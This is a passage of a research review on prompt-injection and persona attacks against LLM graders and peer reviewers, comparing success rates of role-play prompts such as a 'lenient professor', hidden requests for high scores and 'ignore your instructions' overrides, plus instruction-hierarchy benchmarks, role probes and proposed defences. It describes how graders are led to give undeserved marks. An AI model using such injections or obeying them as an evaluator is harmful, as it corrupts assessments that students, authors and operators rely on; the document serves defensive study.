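| Technique | New identity? | Demand for full marks? | Mean success | Mean inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient professor | Yes | Yes | 88.11% | 50.87 |
| Expert in a secret code | Yes | Yes | 37.02% | 3.02 |
| Research pretext | No | Yes | 47.49% | 18.58 |
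| Bare demand | No | Yes | 25.00% | 0.63 |
| Judge without restrictions | Yes | No | 22.95% | −0.71 |
| Exam proctor who reasons step by step | Yes | No | 21.72% | −0.01 |

A new identity alone and the demand alone both had little effect, but the lenient professor combined the two and succeeded almost every time. The expert in a secret code also combined them but averaged only 37%, with rates from 13% on Gemma 3 4B to 74% on Llama 3.1, so the combination isn't always enough. A generous professor may give the model a reason to award full marks to bad work, whereas expertise in a code doesn't. The study's samples differ in too many other ways to test this explanation. For instance, the exam proctor isn't a lenient character, and that sample asks for marks based on the answer's format.

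The technique closest to leniency without a demand for full marks appeals to the grader's relationship with the student. Its sample describes the grader's role as encouraging students to grow and asks for a passing mark. It succeeded in 35% of attempts and raised marks by 6 points on average. This increase is closer to the modest shifts that operators' own lenient personas caused in capable graders than to the 51-point increase from the lenient professor. In Sahoo and colleagues' results, a change of identity did little damage unless the text also specified what to award, though they conclude that operators should freeze the grader's persona.

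### How much is ordinary grading error?

Eight of the 17 techniques have mean success rates between 21% and 25%, although their average inflation lies between −6.3 and +0.6 marks. They include the bare demand, the order to ignore instructions, the two weakest personas and a technique that mostly adds emojis. About a fifth of the marks would probably have been too high without any of these techniques, since such different texts are unlikely to all have the same moderate effect on a grader.

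A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. If a grader's marks follow a bell curve centred on the true mark and miss it by about 15 on average, 22% of them will be more than 15 too high, and each of those will count as a successful attack. Graders this inaccurate are not unusual. In the exam study by Habibullah and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with a neutral persona was wrong by an average of 7.3 marks out of 35, equivalent to 21 out of 100.

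The threshold for success may also be lower than it looks. The paper's definition leaves unclear whether an excess of 15% means 15 marks on the 100-mark scale or 15% of the program's true mark. The incorrect programs had low true marks, so under the second reading an excess of only about 5 marks would count as a success.

Results for the unaltered programs would settle the matter. Sahoo and colleagues report that each model graded those programs too, but the table has no row for them. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using the mark each answer received without an attack as the reference.

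Without that row, the difference between the bare demand (25%) and the order to ignore instructions (23%) means little. It is also unclear whether GPT-4.1 Mini marked programs 17 points too low because it detected the order and lowered the marks in response, or because it grades harshly in general. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Of the 102 success rates in the table, 98 are whole multiples of 1/122, which suggests that each comes from about 122 programs, although the collection has 25,000. With 122 programs, a success rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

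Ordinary error can't explain the result for the lenient professor, though. If about 22% of attempts would have succeeded without any attack, the role-play text turned about 85% of the remaining failures into successes, while the bare demand turned about 4%. An average excess of 51 marks is also far more than a slightly generous grader would give.

The table can be used to estimate how completely the rubric lost its influence. Marks run from 0 to 100. Under one technique, Llama 3.2 marked the programs 24.3 points too low on average, so their average true mark must be at least 24.3. Under role-play, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked them 64.8 points too high, so the average true mark can be at most 35.2. If both figures come from the same programs, Gemini gave these incorrect programs an average of at least 89. A perfect program could then have scored at most 11 marks more, compared with a gap of at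 least 65 under correct marking, which is close to displacement. For Llama 3.2, the same calculation gives an average of between 59 and 70, which leaves room for a gap of 30 to 41 marks. That model may still have been using the rubric in part, or it may have obeyed the role-play text in some cases and ignored it in others.

### The harm score and other discrepancies

Sahoo and colleagues also report a harm score for each technique:

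Harm = success rate × score inflation / S_max

For role-play on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the printed value is 5.90. The rubric's maximum is 100 marks, but dividing by 100 would give 0.59. The printed figure requires a divisor of 10:

0.9098 × 64.81 / 10 = 5.90

This puts harm on a scale with a maximum of 10, which matches the paper's description. The score adds no new information, since it is only the product of the other two measures, and it is misleading when inflation is negative. If a technique lowers marks by 5 points on average, its harm score is −0.1 with a success rate of 20% and −0.2 with a rate of 40%, so more frequent overmarking makes the technique look less harmful.

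Llama 3.1's mean success rate across all techniques is 65.8% in the text but 40.36% in the table. The table's figure is probably right, since the 17 entries in that column average 40.36%, and Llama 3.1 has the highest mean either way. The text also describes GPT-4.1 Mini as the most vulnerable model on every metric, although its mean success rate in the table, 26.9%, is the second lowest of the six. Its success rates vary widely between techniques, which the mean does not show. These discrepancies don't affect the role-play average of 88.11%, which matches the six entries in that row.

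### New identities for AI reviewers

A companion experiment by largely the same team has the baseline that the code-grading study lacks. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had 13 models review scientific papers with and without hidden text. The models scored each paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, and a paper needed a total above 20 out of 35 to be accepted. Eight open models reviewed 200 papers, and five commercial models reviewed 50. The sets included some empty conference templates.

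Three of the 15 techniques gave the reviewer a new identity: a curator, an archivist or a solver of riddles. All three sample prompts also steer the model towards the maximum score. Across the eight open models, these techniques raised the share of accepted papers by an average of 33, 31 and 39 percentage points. The two strongest techniques, which disguised or garbled the instruction without using a character, raised it by 45 and 44 points. This suggests that personas are not the best attack on evaluators in general.

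The averages include very different results for individual models. The curator raised acceptances by 79 points on Gemma 3 27B and not at all on Qwen3 30B. On Tulu 3 8B, all three characters raised acceptances by 35.35 points, but so did eight of the other twelve techniques. Tulu seems to have given a fixed assessment whenever the paper contained almost any extra text, so the reviewers' own explanations hardly matter here, and the increase isn't evidence that the characters themselves had an effect.

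None of the three identities changed the acceptance rate of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, although the riddle solver raised GPT-5 Mini's average total by 1.84 marks out of 35. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the curator raised the acceptance rate by 13 percentage points, apparently six papers out of 46. This was the largest rise that any technique achieved on a commercial model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash overmarked 91% of programs when it graded code as the lenient professor, but accepted only 4% more papers when it reviewed them as the curator or the archivist. The two experiments used different tasks and thresholds, and a curator or archivist has no special reason to be generous. The reviewing prompt also included an instruction to begin by presuming rejection. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so 91% shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

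### Plain requests that controlled the verdict

Sahoo and colleagues did not test a plain order on their AI reviewers because they expected it to be easy to filter out. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested even simpler text, with no persona and no order to ignore anything. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper came with no added text, with a short statement that it was good and deserved high scores, or with a short statement that it was bad and deserved low ones.

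| Reviewer | Accepted, no added text | Accepted, favourable request | Accepted, unfavourable request | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 94% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
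| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |

The favourable request alone would be weak evidence, because most of the models that followed the output format accepted at least 85% of papers before any attack. Human reviewers gave a positive rating in 43% of cases, and the models' instructions said that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. Mistral Medium's acceptance rate could rise only from 99% to 100%. Of these models, only GPT-5 Mini had a rate that could rise much, and it went from 54% to 100%.

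The unfavourable request gives much clearer evidence of control. Under it, five models that had accepted between 54% and 99% of the papers accepted none. The same models accepted almost every paper under the favourable request, so a paper's quality had practically no influence on whether they accepted it. The requests therefore displaced the accept-or-reject decision without a persona, though they may not have displaced the whole review. An acceptance could mean a rating of 6, 8 or 10, so the models may still have ranked papers within the accepted group. The requests also had little effect on the models' summaries, which suggests that the models still read the papers normally.

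Three models in the table barely reacted to either request, but they weren't necessarily resistant, because at least 56% of their ratings were values that the review form doesn't allow. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate. The untuned Qwen model in *GradingAttack* may be a similar case.

### The same model with a stricter review procedure

A second peer-review experiment found a much smaller effect on GPT-5 Mini. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used 1,441 papers from the ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 conferences. They hid an order to ignore all instructions and write only a positive review. The model's average rating rose from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10.

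The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Keuper counted acceptances and Zhu and colleagues averaged ratings. On the ICLR papers, 82% of the model's normal ratings were already 6 or higher, so the attack could have added at most 18 percentage points on Keuper's measure. The reviewing instructions also differed. Zhu and colleagues supplied a reference paper for every possible rating and told the model to give that rating only if the new paper was better. This concrete standard may have made it harder for a general request to raise the ratings, although the studies also worded and hid the text differently.

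A specific demand had a stronger effect than the general order. When Zhu and colleagues asked for a perfect 10, GPT-5 Mini gave one in 30% of cases and the older GPT-4o Mini in nearly 57%. GPT-5 Mini never gave a 10 without this demand, so ordinary grading error can't explain its 30%. At least for that model, this result shows how well a plain demand works much more clearly than the 25% in the code-grading study.

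The same experiment includes a persona set by the operator. When the reviewing instructions told GPT-5 Mini to act as the most critical member of a committee, the share of ICLR papers rated 8 fell from 50% to 7%. The average rating, calculated from the published distribution, fell from about 6.8 to 5.8. This drop is nearly three times the increase caused by the hidden order, but an operator has more authority than an author. The instructions also told the model to assume that most submissions are mediocre or flawed, so here too the persona's effect is hard to separate from the effect of direct orders.

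Plain orders can also raise school essay marks considerably. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an injected override told the grader to replace its instructions and award the highest mark. It raised marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. In the code-grading study, the printed sample of the bare demand doesn't tell the grader to drop its rubric, and the sample of the order to ignore instructions mainly asks for an unrelated output. Neither is a very strong direct jailbreak, so the study may overstate how well the persona does by comparison. However, the essay grader had no protection against injected instructions, and the essay experiment can't show how a lenient persona would have done on the same essays.

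### Simple and elaborate injections

In their survey of judge security, Al Masoud and colleagues take one experiment as a sign that attackers don't need elaborate framing, because a basic injected order beat a more complex text on every judge. Maloyan and Namiot (2025) ran that experiment on five judges and four kinds of task in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The basic injection told the judge to ignore its instructions and award a top score. The more complex text put a long string of rare words before a similar order. Contextual misdirection, a third version, surrounded the order with material that seemed relevant to the task.

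| Judge | Basic order | With rare words | With relevant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% |

The rare words did worse than the basic order on all five judges, by between 4 and 13 points. But the relevant context did better on four of the five, by 9 or 10 points on three of them, so the survey's conclusion is too broad. Rare words add nothing that would make a judge follow the order. Maloyan and Namiot took the technique from the winning entry in a public contest where the aim was to make judges disagree with one another, so it wasn't designed to raise every judge's score. The result for relevant context fits the code-grading study better, because in both cases an order usually worked better with a plausible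 setting, although neither the rare-word version nor the relevant-context version included a persona.

Some of these differences are small for the size of the experiment. Maloyan and Namiot report margins of error of about 3 to 5 points for 200 trials, but the usual formula for a percentage gives 6 or 7. The basic order's 4-point advantage over rare words on GPT-4 could easily be chance, although it is somewhat reassuring that the basic order did better on all five judges.

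The success rates count any attack that moved the score by at least 2 points, up or down, or changed the verdict in a comparison. Every figure in the table could therefore include changes caused by the judge's instability or its reaction to any irrelevant text.

*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) measured how often random text alone changes a verdict. Two small judges, each with 3 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Adding random text to an answer turned the verdict in its favour in 1.2% of cases on one judge and 1.5% on the other. Hand-written commands succeeded in 5.1% and 5.4% of cases, and strings optimised with access to the model in 31.2% and 32.4%. Most of the hand-written commands' success therefore came from their content, but that effect was only about 4 percentage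 points.

In the experiment with five judges, the basic order succeeded on MT-Bench tasks in 42.5% of cases, eight times as often as the hand-written commands against the two small judges. The models, wording and definitions of success differ between studies, so a persona's success rate in one can't be compared with a plain order's rate in another. Random text of the same length as the role-play attack would have been a useful control in the code-grading study too. It would have shown how many of the successes with the lenient professor persona, and how many with the plain orders, would have occurred with any long comment in the code.

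## Why does the system prompt not always prevail?

A rubric in the system prompt should take priority over any persona introduced later in a user message or a student's work, but models learn this priority in training only as a tendency, and its strength varies widely between them. In one recent comparison, when the system prompt and the user conflicted, one model followed the system prompt 10% of the time and another followed it 96% of the time.

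A persona can override a rubric for two main reasons. The model may treat the persona text as if it came from someone entitled to change the grading, or it may identify the source correctly and still answer as the character would.

### A ranking learned in training

The instruction hierarchy (system over user over tool outputs) matters only when two instructions conflict. If the system prompt specifies marks out of 100 and the user asks for friendly comments, the model can give both.

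Ordinary software helps keep the system prompt distinct from other messages by labeling each message and marking where it begins and ends. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain that modern chat systems mark these boundaries with reserved symbols that nobody can produce by typing them into a message. A student therefore can't create a genuine system message.

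A model is supposed to give the system prompt priority over user messages, but no software checks that it does. Developers first trained models to follow instructions, and only later trained them on which instructions to follow in a conflict. That later training makes a model more likely to give the right message priority but doesn't guarantee it, unlike file permissions, which a computer enforces every time.

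Persona requests are hard to handle because they often don't contradict the system prompt. Operators commonly let users choose a tone or a character, so a model that refused every such request would be of little use. Someone who asks a maths tutor to talk like a pirate changes only how the tutor speaks. Someone who asks a grader to be a very lenient teacher may want kinder comments, which the operator might welcome, or higher marks, which would break the rubric. Since the request needn't mention the rubric, the model has to work out that playing the part fully would mean abandoning the operator's task.

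The hierarchy also doesn't resolve conflicts between instructions of the same rank. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) creates such conflicts with eight pairs of opposing personas in a single system prompt and no rule for choosing between them. An operator can accidentally create the same problem by putting a lenient persona and a strict rubric in one system prompt.

### How often the system prompt wins

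In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on direct conflicts between system and user instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in plain prose or in JSON (a data format), and programs to check which instruction the model followed. Each model did 50 tasks under each pair, with each instruction tested in both the system prompt and the user turn. The system and user instructions each had five wordings, and the user's ranged from a plain request to an order to ignore everything earlier. This made about 100,000 conflicts per model.

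Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them, so the tasks themselves were not the difficulty. The share of conflicts that the system prompt won is still an imperfect measure of its authority, because a model may simply prefer prose to JSON, or the first instruction to the second. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore added a control in which both instructions were in the user turn:

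System authority = (share won by an instruction in the system prompt) − (share won by the same instruction when it comes first in a shared user message)

| Model | System authority | Effect of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | strengthens the instruction |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | strengthens the instruction |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | strengthens the instruction |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | none |
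| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | weakens the instruction |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | weakens the instruction |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | weakens the instruction |

Llama-3.1-8B is the extreme case, following the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. Its system authority of −0.29 means that it followed the first of two instructions in a shared user message at least 29% of the time, but followed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role. Its software adds the system text to the user turn, which probably explains why the system prompt made no difference. Model size does not reliably predict the system prompt's effect. The effect grew with size among the Gemma 4 models, but Llama-3.3-70B did almost as badly as Llama-3.1-8B.

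An explicit instruction to ignore earlier instructions cut compliance with the system prompt to 2% or less on both Llama models. Compliance did not drop comparably on the three models that were more likely to follow an instruction when it was in the system prompt. A more authoritative system prompt raised compliance by 27 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Some models also pointed out the conflict without resolving it. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34% of its replies, yet the system prompt had no extra authority on that model. A grader can therefore report a suspicious instruction and still give an unsound mark.

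Newer models do better on average. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on conflicts where a user challenged a rule in the system prompt or where text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's request. The table shows how often some of these models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
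|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| **Mean of all 32** | **84.6%** | **69.6%** |

Both columns matter for evaluators because a teacher's request is a user instruction, while a submission should have no more authority than a tool result.

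Compliance also depended on what the higher-ranking instruction protected. When it conflicted with users' requests, models followed limits on topic and stance most often (93.8%) and a ban on all tool use least often (53.2%). When it conflicted with instructions in tool outputs, they protected private information (80.3%) and resisted unauthorised actions (77.7%) more reliably than they kept their reports accurate and complete (66.7%) or their answers in the proper form (49.8%). When a tool output contained an instruction to misrepresent its contents, they stayed accurate in only 45.4% of cases. Giving an undeserved mark is more like making a false report than taking a forbidden action, so evaluators' compliance may fall in the lower part of this range.

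A persona request resembles what McCauley and colleagues call an indirect request, which leads to a forbidden result without openly asking for it. Models complied with the system prompt in 85.8% of conflicts when the user challenged a rule directly and in 83.1% when the request was indirect. This gap is too small to explain why the lenient-professor persona in the code-grading study succeeded so much more often than a plain order. The wording of the system prompt mattered more. When users challenged a rule directly, adding clauses that explicitly rejected attempts to override it raised compliance with the system prompt from 78.3% to 93.2%. Compliance was 85.0% with a still stricter version, but to pass under that version the model also had to give a prescribed refusal.

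None of these conflicts involved a rival persona. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, did include one. A higher-ranking message gave the model one persona, a lower-ranking message gave it another, and the model had to introduce itself. A second model then judged which persona the introduction resembled more. Moon and colleagues divided each score by the score without the rival instruction:

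Compliance = score with the conflict / score without it

When personas conflicted, the six models with detailed results followed the higher-ranking message about 69% of the time, averaged over six languages and all three pairings of system, user and tool. This fell to about 46% when the higher-ranking message asked for a translation and the lower-ranking one asked the model to answer questions about the same passage. Across all kinds of conflict, GPT-5's compliance stayed above 95%, while Qwen3-30B's averaged about 21%.

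Neither test covers a persona override of an evaluator, which combines the two situations because a persona displaces a task. A model might introduce itself as a lenient teacher and still apply the rubric as before.

The two benchmarks give opposite results on whether models handle system-user or user-tool conflicts worse. Moon and colleagues found system-user conflicts the hardest, with compliance averaging 45% across 13 models, compared with 61% for user-tool conflicts. McCauley and colleagues found the reverse. The benchmarks tested different models and different conflicts, so neither ranking holds for language models in general.

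### Reading the outcome before the reply

When the user and the system prompt conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B almost always followed the user, but its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) still differed depending on which one it followed. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found this difference using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activations as input. Using activations at the last token before the reply, the best probe predicted which one the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight.

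A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording and arrangement of the two instructions reached 80%, so the activations added 17 percentage points. The best probe reached 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b, again well above what could be predicted from those visible features.

The probe shows only that information about the outcome was present before the reply began. It doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B registered the system prompt's higher rank and then disregarded it. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out, a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ internally in some way between the two cases.

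They then used such differences to change the outcome. They trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the four resulting directions, and added this average to the activations at layer 12 while the model wrote. Compliance with the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. At a slightly lower strength, the average raised compliance to 0.395, while none of the four directions alone raised it above 0.26. Another direction separated the two outcomes best but raised compliance only to 0.156, so a signal that predicts behaviour well may control it poorly.

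Each conflict had two versions, depending on which instruction was in the system prompt. Compliance rose above 0.65 in six of the eight versions but stayed near zero in the other two. These figures exclude broken text, which strong steering often produced. Under one unsuccessful setting, 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops, yet the automatic check counted more than a quarter as compliant.

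Even fluent replies could comply only on the surface. In one example, where the system prompt required the present tense, the steered model avoided the past tense by switching to the future, and answered a question about saving money by predicting that the reader would fail. All four conflicts concerned format or style, so the experiment is weak evidence that steering could keep a grader to its rubric.

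### How a model infers who is speaking

The hierarchy can work only if the model correctly identifies the source of each piece of text. Ye and colleagues argue that models often fail to do this, and that this failure, which they call role confusion, explains many successful injections. "Role" here means the message role.

To measure it, they trained role probes, which estimate from the activations which label a piece of text has. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data. Messages with the user label also sound like users, so a probe could learn to recognise casual questions instead of the label's effect. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of neutral web text for each model and placed every passage under each label in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same each time, so only the label could cause systematic differences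 in the activations. For each token t with activations h, the probe gives a probability for each label. The probability of the user label is called Userness:

Userness(t) = P(user | h)

They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations, first with the correct labels and then with everything under the tool label. The table shows the average Userness of the text users had written.

| Model | Under the user label | Under the tool label |
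|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The wrong label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the label alone determined how the model represented the text, the last column would be close to zero. The probes had learned only from labels but also responded to style, so these models seem to represent labels and style in much the same way.

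Edelman and colleagues explain how this could happen. In training, text under the user label nearly always sounds like a user, so a model can identify the speaker by style and almost never be wrong. This shortcut fails only when someone puts user-like text under a different label.

To link Userness to behaviour, Ye and colleagues placed the same harmful command in web pages 1,000 times, using 212 templates that changed only the surrounding text. Some templates claimed that the command came from a source such as the user or a tool. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise each page. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. In a statistical model that accounted for the claimed source, each 10-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (coefficient 6.01).

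The surrounding text could also have affected the agent in another way, such as by making the command more prominent, so this alone doesn't prove that the command's apparent source caused the successes. A separate attack that imitated the model's own reasoning provides stronger evidence. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when Ye and colleagues reworded the same argument in ordinary prose.

For system text, position mattered more than the label, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt after 100 tokens. The probe gave the real system prompt about a 5% probability of being system text, but gave unlabelled text at the beginning close to 100%. Even when the system prompt came first, this probability fell the later the text appeared. The last criteria of a long rubric may therefore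 carry less authority than the first, although the experiment did not include a rubric.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the probes could predict if the system prompt or the user would prevail in an ordinary conflict. In 160 such conflicts, the ratio of the system and user probabilities gave an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen conflict the user won gets a higher predicted risk than one the system prompt won, so 0.5 is chance level. The number of tokens gave an AUC of only 0.59. Apparent source thus explains some of the outcomes but leaves many unexplained.

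Edelman and colleagues later qualified the emphasis on style. They reported that models rely on both content and formatting that resembles a message boundary, in proportions that differ by model. They tested tool outputs that imitated a user message in both content and formatting. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the malicious tasks placed in these outputs, compared with 49.8% when the user sent them. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 29.7% and 28.6%. However, the test let the attacker insert any characters, including some that a careful application would filter out.

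*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) provides evidence that models keep some information about what a piece of text is for. It independently varied whether a command in a user message was an authorised instruction or only data, and whether the command was in quotation marks. Probes could still distinguish instructions from data when the link between quotation marks and the command's role in the training examples was reversed in the test. A model may therefore obey a command even when it carries the information that the command is only data.

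Role probes measure who seems to be speaking, not which character the model is playing. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot to mark like a lenient colleague. The request comes from the user and reads like a user's request, so a high Userness score would be correct. If the model then abandons a rubric in the system prompt, the cause isn't confusion about where the request came from.

Ye and colleagues speculate that outside text could change a model's character as well as its view of who is speaking. For instance, an enthusiastic product page might make the model more enthusiastic and more likely to recommend the product. They did not test this idea.

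"Role confusion" also has a second meaning, closer to a persona. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it for a model that answers as a character in the user's story instead of as an assistant. This happened as a side effect of a training method, without anyone impersonating a more trusted source.

### What a system-prompt role changes inside a model

A persona in the system prompt has its own measurable effect on the activations. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, studied six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In every role, the models answered the same 90 questions, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the other fields. The effect of a role on one question is a simple difference:

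Role effect = activations with the role − activations with the default prompt

Both sides of each subtraction use the same question, so the difference excludes most of the question's effect. Averaging these differences gives a role vector. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues gave more weight to better role-play and equal weight to the two sets of questions.

Each role's vector was built 30 times in separate runs, and every vector was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other. This held even for the mergers lawyer and the professor of corporate law, whose knowledge overlaps. Outside a role's field, the answers rarely expressed the role fully, but it could usually still be identified from the activations. A persona can therefore be present inside a model whose answers look neutral. The same may be true of the graders whose marks hardly changed under a persona, although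 nobody has measured their activations in this way.

Adding a role vector to Qwen2.5-7B's activations, with no role in the prompt, made the model play the role more often. At one common setting, the share of answers fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random vector of the same size had no clear effect. Prompting the model with the role instead worked about as well overall and much better in the role's own field (80.0% against 55.6% for the vector). On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were just as stable but barely changed the answers. As in the steering experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, a direction that identifies something inside a model doesn't necessarily control it.

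Between 36% and 84% of each role vector, measured by squared length, lay along a direction common to all six roles. This may partly reflect a move away from the model's default assistant character, which other researchers have represented as a direction called the Assistant Axis. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the part specific to each role raised the share of answers in role by 16.9 percentage points on its own, compared with only 4.4 for the common part.

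Adherence to a role in the system prompt also declined without any attack. Over conversations of 30 turns, the average adherence score, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 2.37 to 2.19 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.44 to 2.11 for Llama-3.1-8B. An evaluator that starts a new conversation for each submission would largely avoid this decline, but one that a teacher uses in a single long chat might not.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues studied harmless occupations, not graders, and assigned every role in the system prompt, so their results don't show what happens when a user introduces a second persona. The second persona could replace the operator's role in the activations, combine with it, or have a weaker effect because users rank below operators.

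### Misjudged authority or adopted character?

Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack that correspond to the two explanations of a persona override. Some attacks exploit the hierarchy by making text appear to come from a higher-ranking source. Others are meant to stop the model from applying the hierarchy, for instance with a made-up scenario.

If an override works because the model misjudges the text's authority, the text's apparent source matters most, and the character should add little. If it works because the model adopts the character, it can work even when the text clearly comes from the user, and its success should depend on whether that character would plausibly give the requested mark.

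| Test | If authority is misjudged | If a character is adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Make the text look less like an operator's message | Overrides become rarer | Little change |
| Replace the persona with a plain order that seems equally authoritative | Works about as well | Works less well |
| Keep the demand but use a character with no reason to be generous | Works about as well | Works less well |
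| Look for the best internal predictor | Role probes applied to the persona text | Role vectors measured during grading |
| Compare marks for good and bad work | The ordered mark for both | Marks that fit the character, often still higher for good work |

The code-grading results of Sahoo and colleagues partly fit each explanation. The lenient professor did much better than the expert in a secret code, which favours the adopted-character explanation, since only the professor has a reason to be generous. But on GPT-4.1 Mini, the research pretext did as well as the professor, even though it involves no character. Claiming that the grading is part of a study may work by making the demand seem authorised, which is closer to the misjudged-authority explanation.

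In the exam study by Habibullah and colleagues, specific orders did far more damage than a harsh character, which is evidence against a strong version of the adopted-character explanation. Both the orders and the character came from the operator, so the damage can't be explained by the model misjudging who had authority.

For some models, neither explanation is necessary. Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user's instruction over the system prompt's, even when both are visible and correctly labelled. An override in the user turn could succeed for the same reason. Any of the three explanations could account for the same wrong mark, so the final mark alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

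A direct test would put the rubric in the system prompt and the same demand in the user turn, with and without a lenient character, and with and without signs of the operator's authority. The experimenter would apply role probes and a role vector for leniency while the model graded both good and bad work. The results would matter for defence because marking the source of text more clearly should help against misjudged authority but would do little to stop a grader from playing a character that a user openly requested.

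## Does a fixed system prompt protect the evaluator?

A system prompt that only the operator can edit stops students and authors from rewriting the rubric, but it doesn't stop the model from following other text. In the most direct test on judges, attacks on a maths grader were at least as successful with the grading instructions in the system message as in the user message.

### A frozen persona

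Sahoo and colleagues found that a lenient character in students' code misled six graders in 88% of attempts. They proposed several defences but tested none of them. One is to freeze the grader's persona by having the operator keep it on its own server and reject any text that would alter the grader's identity, tone or task. Their other proposals include removing comments from the code, accepting only marks in a fixed format, and having an ordinary program rerun the tests and limit how far the model can raise a mark.

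Freezing the persona might not have helped in Sahoo and colleagues' own experiment. Students could change only the code they submitted, so they already couldn't alter the operator's instructions in any run. In the printed sample, the lenient persona is in the program's comments. Removing the comments would delete it, but with a frozen system prompt the model would still read it. However, Sahoo and colleagues describe combining the code, the rubric and the system prompt into one final prompt, and they don't specify whether the rubric had the system label. The model might have followed the rubric more closely if it had been in a separate system message.

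Calling a system prompt "fixed" can mean that only the operator can change its text, which ordinary software can fully enforce. It can also mean that the model still applies the text after reading a submission, which depends on the model's training.

An operator also has to choose which persona to fix. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) assigned models everyday roles from a public collection of prompts and measured how easily attackers could get forbidden content from them. A philosophy tutor role raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, while a performance engineer role lowered it by 10. Neither the type of role nor the wording readily explained the differences. The attacks sought forbidden content, not better marks, but the result suggests that it is worth testing a persona before fixing it.

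### Protecting the text of the prompt

An operator who keeps outsiders away from the system prompt rules out the more dangerous kind of attack. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on a judge's system prompt were considerably more effective than attacks through user content.

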